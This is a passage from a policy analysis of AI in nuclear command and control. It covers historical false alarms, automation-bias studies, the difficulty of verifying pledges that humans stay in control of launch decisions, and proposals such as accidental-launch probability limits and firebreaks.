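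Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Getto (2026) writes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that he did not report the alert up the chain of command, whereas Scharre says he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre's version matches what Petrov said in later interviews. The difference matters because by saying nothing, Petrov would have made the decision for his superiors instead of giving them a chance to disagree.

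Each of these men could judge the alarm against something else. Slemon knew a fact from the news, the officers in 1979 had raw sensor data, and Petrov had a view about American strategy and a low opinion of his equipment. This supports the critics, since otherwise each would have had only the alarm to rely on. But it also suggests that the critics' first premise is slightly too strong. A president knows where his rival is and whether their countries are quarrelling, whatever software his warning officers use, and may even be able to telephone him. It is unclear whether he would let such knowledge outweigh a report of "high confidence" from his own military.

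These cases can't show that human doubt is reliable. All the alarms were false, so anyone who doubted them was bound to be right, and no real missile attack has shown how often sceptics would dismiss a true warning. Petrov's inference was reasonable but fragile, because an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have begun with only a few missiles.

Officers caught all three alarms before a leader had to decide anything. Under the narrow reading of the pledges, a government could replace all those officers with software and still comply.

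### Do people accept a machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they would have done better to take.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest experiment in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an identification,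 and participants could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably switched in a little under half of their disagreements with it. In the statistical model, people who knew almost nothing about AI switched in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a modest background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence.

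The experiment offers only moderate support for the critics' second premise. Its main measure counts all changes of answer, good and bad. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. They did change their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. But those rounds combined less time with worse pictures, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure.

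In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the right answer without help.

| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
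|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. In those rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer less than half as often as the public did. Among participants who started with the right answer, the rate of switching must be somewhat higher in both groups, since the row also includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

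Kahn and colleagues take the last row to show that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. That is hard to believe, because the AI was right in only about half of these rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet didn't switch because their first answer already matched the AI's correct one. If so, the study provides little evidence about algorithm aversion, though its findings on automation bias are unaffected.

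Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit military training for the cadets' better results but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups also took the survey three years apart, and more than half of the cadets contacted didn't complete it.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had reportedly undergone "extensive testing and training" as when its testing was still under way. In the experiment, that description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues still regard the cadets' trust as well judged, which it would be in ordinary life. The same trust would be harder to justify for nuclear warning software, because the software would come with the strongest endorsement an armed force can give and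 its operators would have no real attacks to check it against.

A system's good record may also make the people using it less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An early-warning program that worked without incident for ten years would fall into the first group.

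None of this work reproduced a nuclear crisis. The stakes were imaginary, no generals were advising the participants, and the cadets spent a median of twelve minutes on the survey. The work also didn't test the second kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, which would make leaders more careful than survey participants. The second premise is probably true of some people some of the time. That is enough to support the critics' conclusion, but the experiments don't show that a leader would usually defer to the machine.

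### Present but not in control

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot tracks and classifies approaching objects and can fire at them largely automatically. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles.

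Scharre argues that the operators were only nominally in control and that "the machine was" actually in control, because they were running a complex system they didn't understand in conditions it couldn't handle. The crews lacked competence, one of the four conditions, and their picture of the threat came mostly from the system that had got it wrong. They also had very little time, because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may be killed by it. A president whose missile silos are under threat would face similar pressure.

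Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents slightly differently, as a cascade of human and machine failures made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. On that account, the operators' psychology was only part of the problem, because their organisation had already chosen to rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standard procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault rather than a biased operator. Training individuals to be sceptical won't help much in that case.

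Getto sees the same rubber-stamping in Gaza, where investigators questioned whether people could meaningfully review so many AI-generated targets. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose, because someone who approves a thousand targets a day gets bored, and a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons probably wouldn't.

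People can also wrongly overrule a machine that is right, and this has killed far more people than the Patriot accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it based on their own mistaken judgment. Effective control therefore allows people to introduce errors as well as correct the machine's.

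### Would a leader defer?

The most direct reply to the critics is that politicians don't behave like survey participants. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment" on the most important decision of his life. Leaders are confident in their own judgment. Elected leaders also have to consider voters, and in the United States only 3% of voters would trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power, and China's system reserves nuclear launch authority for one man.

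The argument that a leader would not defer to a machine is convincing if the machine is giving him an order, or a recommendation he already has reason to dislike. It is less convincing for launch under attack, where he has no judgment of his own until an officer briefs him. Even if he would never defer to a machine, he may defer to a general who has already done so.

AI Frontiers also gives some evidence against its own position. It says that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first frantic days, before anyone had debated them thoroughly. If software drafts the first assessment, that assessment may influence a leader more than anything they hear afterwards.

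A second reply is that humans are a poor standard of comparison. In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anybody noticing. Scharre cited this at the CSIS debate as evidence that the military would mishandle AI. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University answered that an automated reminder might have prevented it. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could help, but he wouldn't extend the point to nuclear decisions. He said self-driving cars may now be safer than human drivers, but they became so by having accidents on real roads, and nobody can improve a nuclear warning system that way.

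Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist who argued the other side, wanted AI across almost the entire command system. She hoped it would give the president longer to think, but insisted that it must not replace human judgment. She excluded only the automated release of nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop". Taken literally, that would permit a system that fires unless somebody stops it, though the rest of her argument suggests she was speaking loosely. She also said that responsibility for a mistake always comes back to the person who decides. But when the moderator asked whether one could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to a decision that went wrong, she said no.

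That exchange probably best illustrates the difference between formal and effective control. Mineiro can always name the commander who gives the order, but someone else may have controlled what the commander believed, and she can't always name that person.

Better training and design could narrow the gap. The cadets' results are somewhat encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's output and check it independently. Getto wants a rule that commanders receive a readable explanation before acting on any AI recommendation. But Kahn and colleagues also note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and Scharre adds that a language model's explanation of its answer may not give the real reason for it. Checking independently is safer but takes time, and although warning officers could practise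 it for years, a president might have to learn it during a 30-second briefing.

Finally, AI might catch false alarms that people would miss. Lin thinks it could resolve conflicting signals faster, but warns that in some circumstances it might produce more false signs of attack. Software that accounted for the moon's position would have dismissed the 1960 alarm, and software that tracked the angle of the sun might have dismissed the one in 1983. These fixes are easy in hindsight, but the next false alarm will probably have a cause that nobody has programmed for. Someone will then need to ask, as Slemon and Petrov did, whether an attack makes sense at all. Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent because there is no clear record of right answers to test it against. Scharre makes a similar point about using AI to predict a surprise attack.

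A program that searches only for reasons to doubt an alarm would raise fewer of these problems. If it had its own connection to the sensors, it could give officers the outside information that effective control requires. If it found no fault, they would be no worse off than before, provided they didn't treat that as confirmation of the alarm. However, it might lead them to dismiss a real warning. A country with submarines at sea would then lose missiles in silos but could still retaliate, whereas believing a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

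## Whether anyone could check that a pledge is kept

Missile crews would receive the same coded message whether a president or a computer had ordered the strike. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, conclude that even if every nuclear-armed state promised to keep humans in control, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, also warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of one another's weapons.

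Some parts of a pledge are harder for a rival to check than others. A rival has some chance of learning whether a person must turn a key, but very little chance of learning whether an officer really examined the warning.

### What verification needs

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, describes verification between states as a way for the parties to an agreement to determine whether the behaviour they observe fits the limits they accepted. For that they need:

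- a defined obligation, so that both sides know what would count as a violation;
- an observable, meaning something that looks different when a state complies and when it doesn't;
- access to that observable, from orbit or on the ground;
- detection early enough to respond before the violation has done its harm.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, provided all of this. Each side could deploy at most 700 ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers combined, with at most 1,550 warheads on them, and could have at most 800 launchers in total. The treaty defined these terms in detail and sometimes arbitrarily. For example, a bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. This rule measured a bomber's destructive power poorly but left little room for dispute.

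Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each side could count the other's silos and submarine launch tubes by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with the satellites. Each side's inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Its warheads were covered to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them.

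Checking missiles one at a time can reveal large-scale cheating after only a few inspections. If a country had put undeclared warheads on a fifth of its missiles, one random check would have a 20% chance of finding such a missile, and ten would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. Loading enough extra warheads to matter would also take months, giving the other side time to respond.

New START's verification measures did not survive the collapse in relations between the United States and Russia. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Panda and McKeon write that the obstacles to nuclear verification have been mainly political rather than technical. Kimball wants the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT to freeze their numbers of strategic launchers, partly because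 each could check the others fairly easily with its own remote sensors. Satellites could not verify a pledge about who decides to use nuclear weapons, because that decision, unlike a launcher, is not visible from above.

### The case that nobody could check

The argument that human-control pledges are unverifiable has five premises:

1. Governments haven't defined what the pledges require.
2. Remote sensors can't see what software does.
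3. Nuclear command systems are too secret to open to inspectors, who would learn how to attack them.
4. A state can change its code after an inspection.
5. A state can follow one procedure in peacetime and another in a crisis.

Poor definitions are the easiest of these problems to fix. Two governments could agree, for example, that no missile may launch unless two people at the launch site act. Congress's phrase "positive human actions in execution" is already fairly close to such a rule.

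Human control is harder to define for the earlier steps in the process. An officer could satisfy a rule that he must approve every fused estimate by pressing a key after two seconds. A rule that he must understand the estimate would come much closer to effective control, but no inspector could check whether he had complied. A government that wants a checkable pledge will therefore be tempted to promise something narrower, as New START's negotiators did when they counted bombers instead of the bombs inside them.

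The claim about remote sensors is true, but it doesn't by itself show that a pledge can't be checked. Satellites couldn't always tell missiles apart either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could distinguish them with a radiation detector. The limits of satellites mattered little because inspectors had access and something physical to measure.

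The same paper argues that AI offers no comparable measurement. Researchers are studying how trained models reach their outputs, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Andrew Fishberg, an MIT doctoral student, similarly writes in his chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) that algorithms "lack isotopic signatures" and that data centres are neither uniquely military nor easy to monitor.

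Fishberg also discusses a different kind of verification, a mathematical proof that a program will stay within its specification, which he says is becoming possible for certain classes of AI problems. Such a proof would help a government trust its own software, but a rival would still have to establish that the proven program was the one in use.

A rival wouldn't always need to understand the software to check that a pledge is kept. If a missile can't launch until two people turn keys, inspectors can examine the keys and ignore the software upstream. This helps verify compliance under the middle reading of the pledges, which requires humans to carry out the launch as well as authorise it. It doesn't help under the wide reading, which concerns the information people get from software before they decide.

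On the narrow reading, a pledge requires only that a human authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Even this is hard to check, because launch crews know only that a valid order has arrived. Inspectors who watched them turn their keys could not tell whether the order came from the president. They would have to examine the place where orders originate, which a state would guard even more closely than a launch site.

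### Secrecy and access

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why access is so hard to negotiate. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but too much exposes a state's weaknesses to an enemy. Sometimes the least transparency that would satisfy a rival is more than the state can safely allow. Both then keep arming, even though they would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

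New START worked because the negotiators could separate the weapon counts they needed from the details they wanted to hide. A satellite can count the launch tubes of a submarine in port without revealing where the submarine will patrol, and the locations of missile silos were already known.

It is hard to see how a state could prove that it keeps such a pledge without revealing information that would help an enemy attack its nuclear command system. To prove that officers confirm every warning, it would have to show where they work, which sensors they rely on, how long they take and whom they call next. An enemy planning to blind the warning system or cut off the leadership would want the same information. Even learning that one overworked team at one headquarters checked the software's estimates would show inspectors where an attack could disrupt the system, as well as confirming the pledge.

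The technology makes the trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two things determine how hard it is to control a dual-use technology (one with both military and civilian uses). The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, only intrusive inspections will detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. If it is used throughout both, inspectors will also see much that is unrelated to what they are checking.

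AI in nuclear command is hard to verify because its military uses can resemble civilian ones and because inspections could expose other military systems. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images may differ from software that counts lorries only in its training data. The Pentagon also wants to connect its nuclear and conventional networks, so an inspector who followed warning data through the system would soon see equipment for conventional war. Human-control pledges add a difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe's distinction between military and civilian uses doesn't cover. A rival would need to distinguish software that advises from software that acts, and these could be the same program with different permissions.

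Still, governments can become less secretive. Soviet governments resisted inspections on their territory for decades, but under the INF Treaty, American inspectors spent thirteen years outside the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant checking what came out. The precedent is encouraging about whether states would agree to inspections, but less encouraging about whether inspections would work here. Missiles were too big to hide and had to leave the plant through a gate, while a command network has no single place through which every decision must pass in a form that inspectors could recognise.

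States may also object to granting access under rules they did not help write. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese expert who would include "AI-related red lines in nuclear command" in the AI dialogue with Washington, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Strict reciprocity might answer this objection to one-sided inspection. But equal access could still affect states unequally, since a state with fewer weapons and command posts has more to lose from revealing any of them.

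### After the inspectors leave

If a state did let inspectors examine its warning software, they could record a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string calculated from the file. Altering even one character of the file would change the hash, so the inspectors could recalculate it on their next visit to see whether the code had changed.

Matching hashes of a state's warning software would show that a file was the same on two dates, but not that the file was the one in use, that no other program was running alongside it, or that nobody had replaced it and put it back in between. A changed hash would also be a poor sign of cheating, because any armed force has to update its software to fix faults and respond to new missiles. A state that never did so would make everyone less safe.

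New START faced a version of this problem, since either side could have added warheads after the inspectors left. But Fishberg notes that software can be copied or altered instantly, whereas technicians need trucks, cranes and months of work to load warheads across a large force. If a single setting determines whether an officer must confirm an alert, a state could change it during a crisis and leave its rival no time to find out.

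Research on verifying agreements about civilian AI is of limited help in checking these pledges. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. The paper covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips, and it cautions that much of the verification technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. A program that rates missile warnings might run on a single rack of computers in a bunker. Nobody could find it by looking for large data centres, and no government would let a rival attach a monitoring device to it. The approaches that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes, probably transfer best to secret military software, because even a small program needs staff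 who know what it does.

The last premise, about crises, is the most serious. Under New START, a country with too many missiles was in violation every day until it removed them. But a state may have no occasion to break a human-control pledge for eighty years, until a crisis that lasts half an hour. It could honour the pledge in every exercise and false alarm, then abandon it, perhaps without having planned to, when its leader feared losing the country's missiles or his own life. Other countries would detect the change only after the missiles had been launched.

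Pledges can be partly checked, because engineers have to build an automatic launch system, connect it to the weapons, test it and maintain it for years, which gives a rival time to notice. But most pledges cover how a state decides to use its weapons and don't forbid it to own a system that could make that decision automatically. Such a system can stay dormant in peacetime, as the Soviet reserve command system did. An inspector who found one switched off would have reason for alarm but would not have found a violation.

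This answer also fails for the upstream work, because a leader needs no new equipment to stop asking his officers for their opinion and start reading the software's estimate off a screen.

### Sealed records of human authorisation

The most developed scheme for proving that a human made a decision comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed it in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In outline, it works like this:

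1. For each attack, the state records the information the operator had, what he did and when he did it.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the record and adds the time.
3. The state keeps the record secret and gives only the hash to an international body.
4. If somebody later questions the attack, the state produces the record and the body calculates the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the state sealed it.

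Hashing appeals to a secretive military because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. The state reveals nothing until a particular case comes up, and then it reveals only that case. Hashing therefore does more than any form of inspection would to ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The hash proves that the record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was made. A state could film an officer pretending to consider a decision that the software had already made. It could also leave an attack out of the records, though the missing record would be incriminating. Even an honest record of an officer pressing "approve" establishes only formal control. To judge effective control, investigators would need to know what was on his screen, how long he looked at it, and whether he had ever rejected anything.

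The scheme could still work fairly well for drones. An army that uses them every week creates hundreds of records, so investigators can check a few at random, and commanders who expect future checks have a reason to comply now. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no similar series of records to sample, and a war that produced the first one might leave nobody able to examine it.

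If a single missile were launched by mistake, a sealed record might eventually persuade the victim that no person had ordered the attack, or that an officer had acted on a false alarm. But the victim would want to know within minutes, while deciding whether to retaliate, and would have little reason to believe a record supplied by the country that had just attacked it.

Sealed records would be more useful for events that happen often. Warning centres routinely assess missile tests, space launches and false signals. A state could seal a record of each assessment, showing what the software reported, who confirmed it and how long that took. It could send the international body a hash every hour, whether or not anything had happened, so that the hashes wouldn't reveal how often its sensors raised an alarm. Years later, or after a dangerous incident, it could open a few of these records to show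 that people had been checking the software's reports.

On the wide reading of the pledge, that would be the only kind of direct evidence a state could produce without letting foreigners into the building. But it would only show how officers behave in quiet periods, and officers who took ten minutes to assess a Norwegian research rocket might take twenty seconds if their own capital seemed to be the target.

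### Exercises, wiring, doctrine and leaks

A state could invite its rivals to watch a command exercise. Observers might see officers questioning an alert, a stand-in for the president choosing an option, and crews checking the order. Rival powers have allowed comparably sensitive visits before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in two Joint Verification Experiments, to try out the instruments each side would use to monitor a treaty.

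Foreign observers at an exercise would see evidence that a human procedure exists and that people know how to follow it, but they couldn't conclude that no other procedure exists. The hosts would also have rehearsed, and would be unlikely to let rivals see aides pressing the president for a quick approval. Shanahan considers exercises insufficient even for a government studying its own system, and foreign observers would see much less. They might learn more from a bad exercise than a good one, because officers who can't appear to act independently of the software even in a rehearsed exercise probably wouldn't do so in a war.

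Hardware is better to inspect than code because it changes slowly and leaves traces. Kimball argues that AI used in early warning and launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority. Pravda.Ru also mentions mechanical two-key systems and one-way "data diodes", which would let a warning network send data to a command centre but receive nothing back. Inspectors could look at the diode, trace the cables around a launch control centre and confirm that a launch needs two keys.

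A state could show convincingly that the launch circuits at one site are separate from its software. It would be much harder to show that no other route to the missiles existed, because careful militaries build backup routes, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Separating the circuits also doesn't stop the software's output from reaching people, since an officer could still read its estimate aloud to the president.

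Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to obtain and the weakest. It can show what a government claims, and changes in its wording may be informative, as when the United States dropped "all actions critical to" in 2026. It may help verification most inside the state that publishes it. An officer who knows that the law requires a positive human act can recognise a breach and has grounds to object, refuse or tell somebody, which a secret policy would not give him.

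Budgets and hearings add to the published evidence in countries where the legislature and press question the government, so compliance with a pledge is easier to monitor there than elsewhere. Chinese officials can read what the head of US Strategic Command tells Congress about AI, but US officials get no equivalent testimony from his Chinese or Russian counterparts.

That leaves leaks and spying, which have produced most of what outsiders know about automation in nuclear command, but slowly. Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, about eight years after the Soviet Union put it into service. The Belyakov document, the best evidence against a fully automatic version, became public 21 years after he wrote it. Clinton's rollback of predelegation also came out through retired generals.

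The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme anyway. Western governments had suspicions but got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. That programme employed tens of thousands of people. A handful of engineers could change the role of nuclear warning software, and with so few people involved, a defector would be less likely to reveal the change.

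Intelligence has other drawbacks as evidence. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may keep quiet to protect the spy, so the violator faces no consequences. Hacking into a rival's command system to see how it works would be more dangerous, because the rival might see the intrusion as preparation for an attack. Even so, a state considering cheating can't be certain that nobody will talk, and that uncertainty is probably the most effective deterrent available.

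The table sets these checks against the three readings. Since each reading includes the one before it, the columns show only what it adds.

| Check | Narrow: a human authorises | Middle: humans also carry out the launch | Wide: humans also control the critical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Who gave an order, after the event and if the record was honest | Which crew members acted, after the event | Who confirmed past alerts, and how quickly |
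| Witnessed exercises | That the procedure includes a leader's decision | That crews know and practise the manual steps | How officers treated the software on that day |
| Separated launch circuits | Little, since software elsewhere might still generate a valid order | Good evidence at the sites inspected, none about other routes | Nothing |
| Published doctrine | What the government claims | What the government claims, and what its crews can insist on | Usually very little, because the details are secret |
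| Leaks and intelligence | Perhaps the existence of an automatic system, often years late | Perhaps unstaffed launch posts or unusual equipment | Fragments that are hard to confirm |

Several weak checks can support one another. If doctrine requires two people to act, inspectors find two keys, crews in an exercise use them, and no defector ever mentions a bypass, a rival can be fairly confident that humans carry out launches. Panda and McKeon think good verification is meant to spare governments from planning for the worst case, and that level of confidence might be enough to do so. But the checks support one another in this way only for the physical steps at the end of the process. For the earlier steps, a rival would have only a few sealed records, a staged exercise and some rumours.

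### What governments have put on the table

Recent diplomacy has mostly avoided the question of verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's read-out of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement, and recommends judging them as confidence-building measures instead.

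The talks before the Shenzhen summit in November covered nuclear weapons specifically. *Исторический договор* (2026), a Russian translation of the South China Morning Post report behind Pravda.Ru's item, describes several weeks of discussions between American, Chinese and Russian officials. One of the newspaper's sources called AI in nuclear command a safe and rather worn topic on which agreement would be easy, because it fitted existing policy. China also offered to discuss nuclear transparency as a simpler alternative to full talks on strategic stability. Russia was more cautious and didn't want commitments that would restrict its armed forces.

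Heather Williams of CSIS told the newspaper that the three might also agree to notify one another of missile launches. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without the customary notice. A notification agreement could be verified in ways that a human-control pledge cannot. States would have to send a message before each test, satellites can detect a launch, and a missing message would be obvious the same day.

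A third idea could have made human control harder to check. *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, a Diário de Notícias summary of the same report, mentions a possible ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Such a ban would remove one way for a war to start, but if it covered spying as well as sabotage, it would also forbid one of the few ways a state could find out what a rival's software does. The leaders adopted none of these measures in Shenzhen.

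## Proposals to make the commitment precise and checkable

A rival could check the last physical steps of a launch much more easily than the warnings and estimates that led to it. Most proposals for strengthening human-control pledges therefore try to state more exactly what humans must do or what AI must not do. One proposal would instead limit the probability of an accidental launch, leaving each state to choose how. Another would give leaders more time, so that software errors matter less.

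### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose judging a nuclear command system by how likely it is to cause an accidental launch, whether or not a human is in the loop. States would first agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set a measurable limit. Their example is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year.

The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe safety features, such as backup systems, without working out how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced numerical estimates, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to use them more widely. By 1986 its benchmark for large releases of radioactive material was fewer than one per million years of reactor operation. A rule like this lets the operator choose the method. The commission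 illustrates this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

A limit of this kind would cover a case that most pledges miss. A president who orders a launch because software falsely reports an attack has kept the pledge on the narrow reading, but the launch would still count against the limit. For that, "accidental" must be defined broadly enough to include launches that a leader orders deliberately on false information. Saltini and Pan don't define the word, but their main example only makes sense on the broad definition.

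The calculation uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with an AI system hallucinating threat data, but they give no numbers. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Illustrative figure | Expected events per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports an attack that isn't happening | Once a year | 1 |
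| Redundant systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Operators checking the source data miss the error too | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| The false report leads to a launch | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

The result is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the limit. It also covers only one kind of fault, while the limit applies to all kinds combined. The state would have to take AI out of some roles or improve its safeguards, for example by making both the redundant systems and the operators ten times better at catching errors.

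Each figure has to apply to cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. Operators might miss one false report in ten overall but half of those that fooled the backup system, because both rely on the same model. The total would then be five times higher, at 1 in 20,000.

The last figure is the weakest, because nobody has data on how often a president wrongly told of an attack would launch. An analyst could defend 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 about as well as 1 in 100, and either would change the answer by a factor of ten.

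Operating experience can't show that the risk of an accidental launch is below the proposed limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If the annual probability of an accidental launch is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A state would therefore need about 30 million system-years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Together, the nuclear-armed states have accumulated roughly 500 country-years without one. That record shows only that the average risk was below about 0.6% a year per country, which is 60,000 times the limit, and this estimate pools very different systems.

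Reactor engineers estimate the likelihood of a meltdown by measuring how often individual pumps and valves fail and combining the results. A state could do the same for the first three rows of the table, since warning centres routinely deal with false signals. However, the reactor record shows that such estimates can be far from the actual accident rate. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents with very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark, though neither plant was American.

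The comparison with reactors fails on enforcement, because a nuclear regulator can demand a plant's data and shut the plant, but no outside body has that power over a nuclear command system. A state would report its probability to a rival, which would have to take it on trust. Sealed records of routine warning assessments could support the figure for operators, but no record could support the figure for the president. A probability is no easier to verify than a human-in-the-loop rule, which Saltini and Pan rightly say is very hard to verify.

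Saltini and Pan also acknowledge that regulators can't always define objective criteria and that the techniques deal poorly with human and organisational failings. The commission therefore kept some prescriptive rules and several layers of safeguards. They accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

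That is a good argument for doing the analysis, but a weaker one for putting the number in an agreement. A government could use an event tree privately to find its weakest safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a risk-assessment framework for the American command system, and the hazards in that framework include the loss of an assured ability to retaliate. A tree that starts with a false report would miss this hazard, because losing that ability makes deliberate attacks more likely rather than accidental ones.

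### Firebreaks

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. These are automatic barriers that block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. For example, AI that assists early warning and launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI-assisted software should not select targets, either for war plans or for "adaptive" targeting once a nuclear war has begun. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests that governments could start with technical talks on how to build such barriers.

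Most of the pledges allow a state to own an automatic launch system as long as it leaves the system switched off. Kimball's disconnection rule would fix this defect. If an inspector found a cable running from AI warning software to the launch circuits, that would be a violation even if nobody had ever used the cable. The rule would not cover an older system that launched on fixed rules without AI, but the general requirement for human approval would.

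Kimball's targeting rule applies at an earlier stage than most of the pledges do, because it would require people to choose the targets. A president can now approve a list of targets chosen by software and still say that he made the decision. Outsiders could not check compliance with the rule, since war plans are among a state's most secret documents. The rule would also need to define "select", because software might find a mobile launcher, match a weapon to it and estimate the civilian deaths, leaving a planner only to agree.

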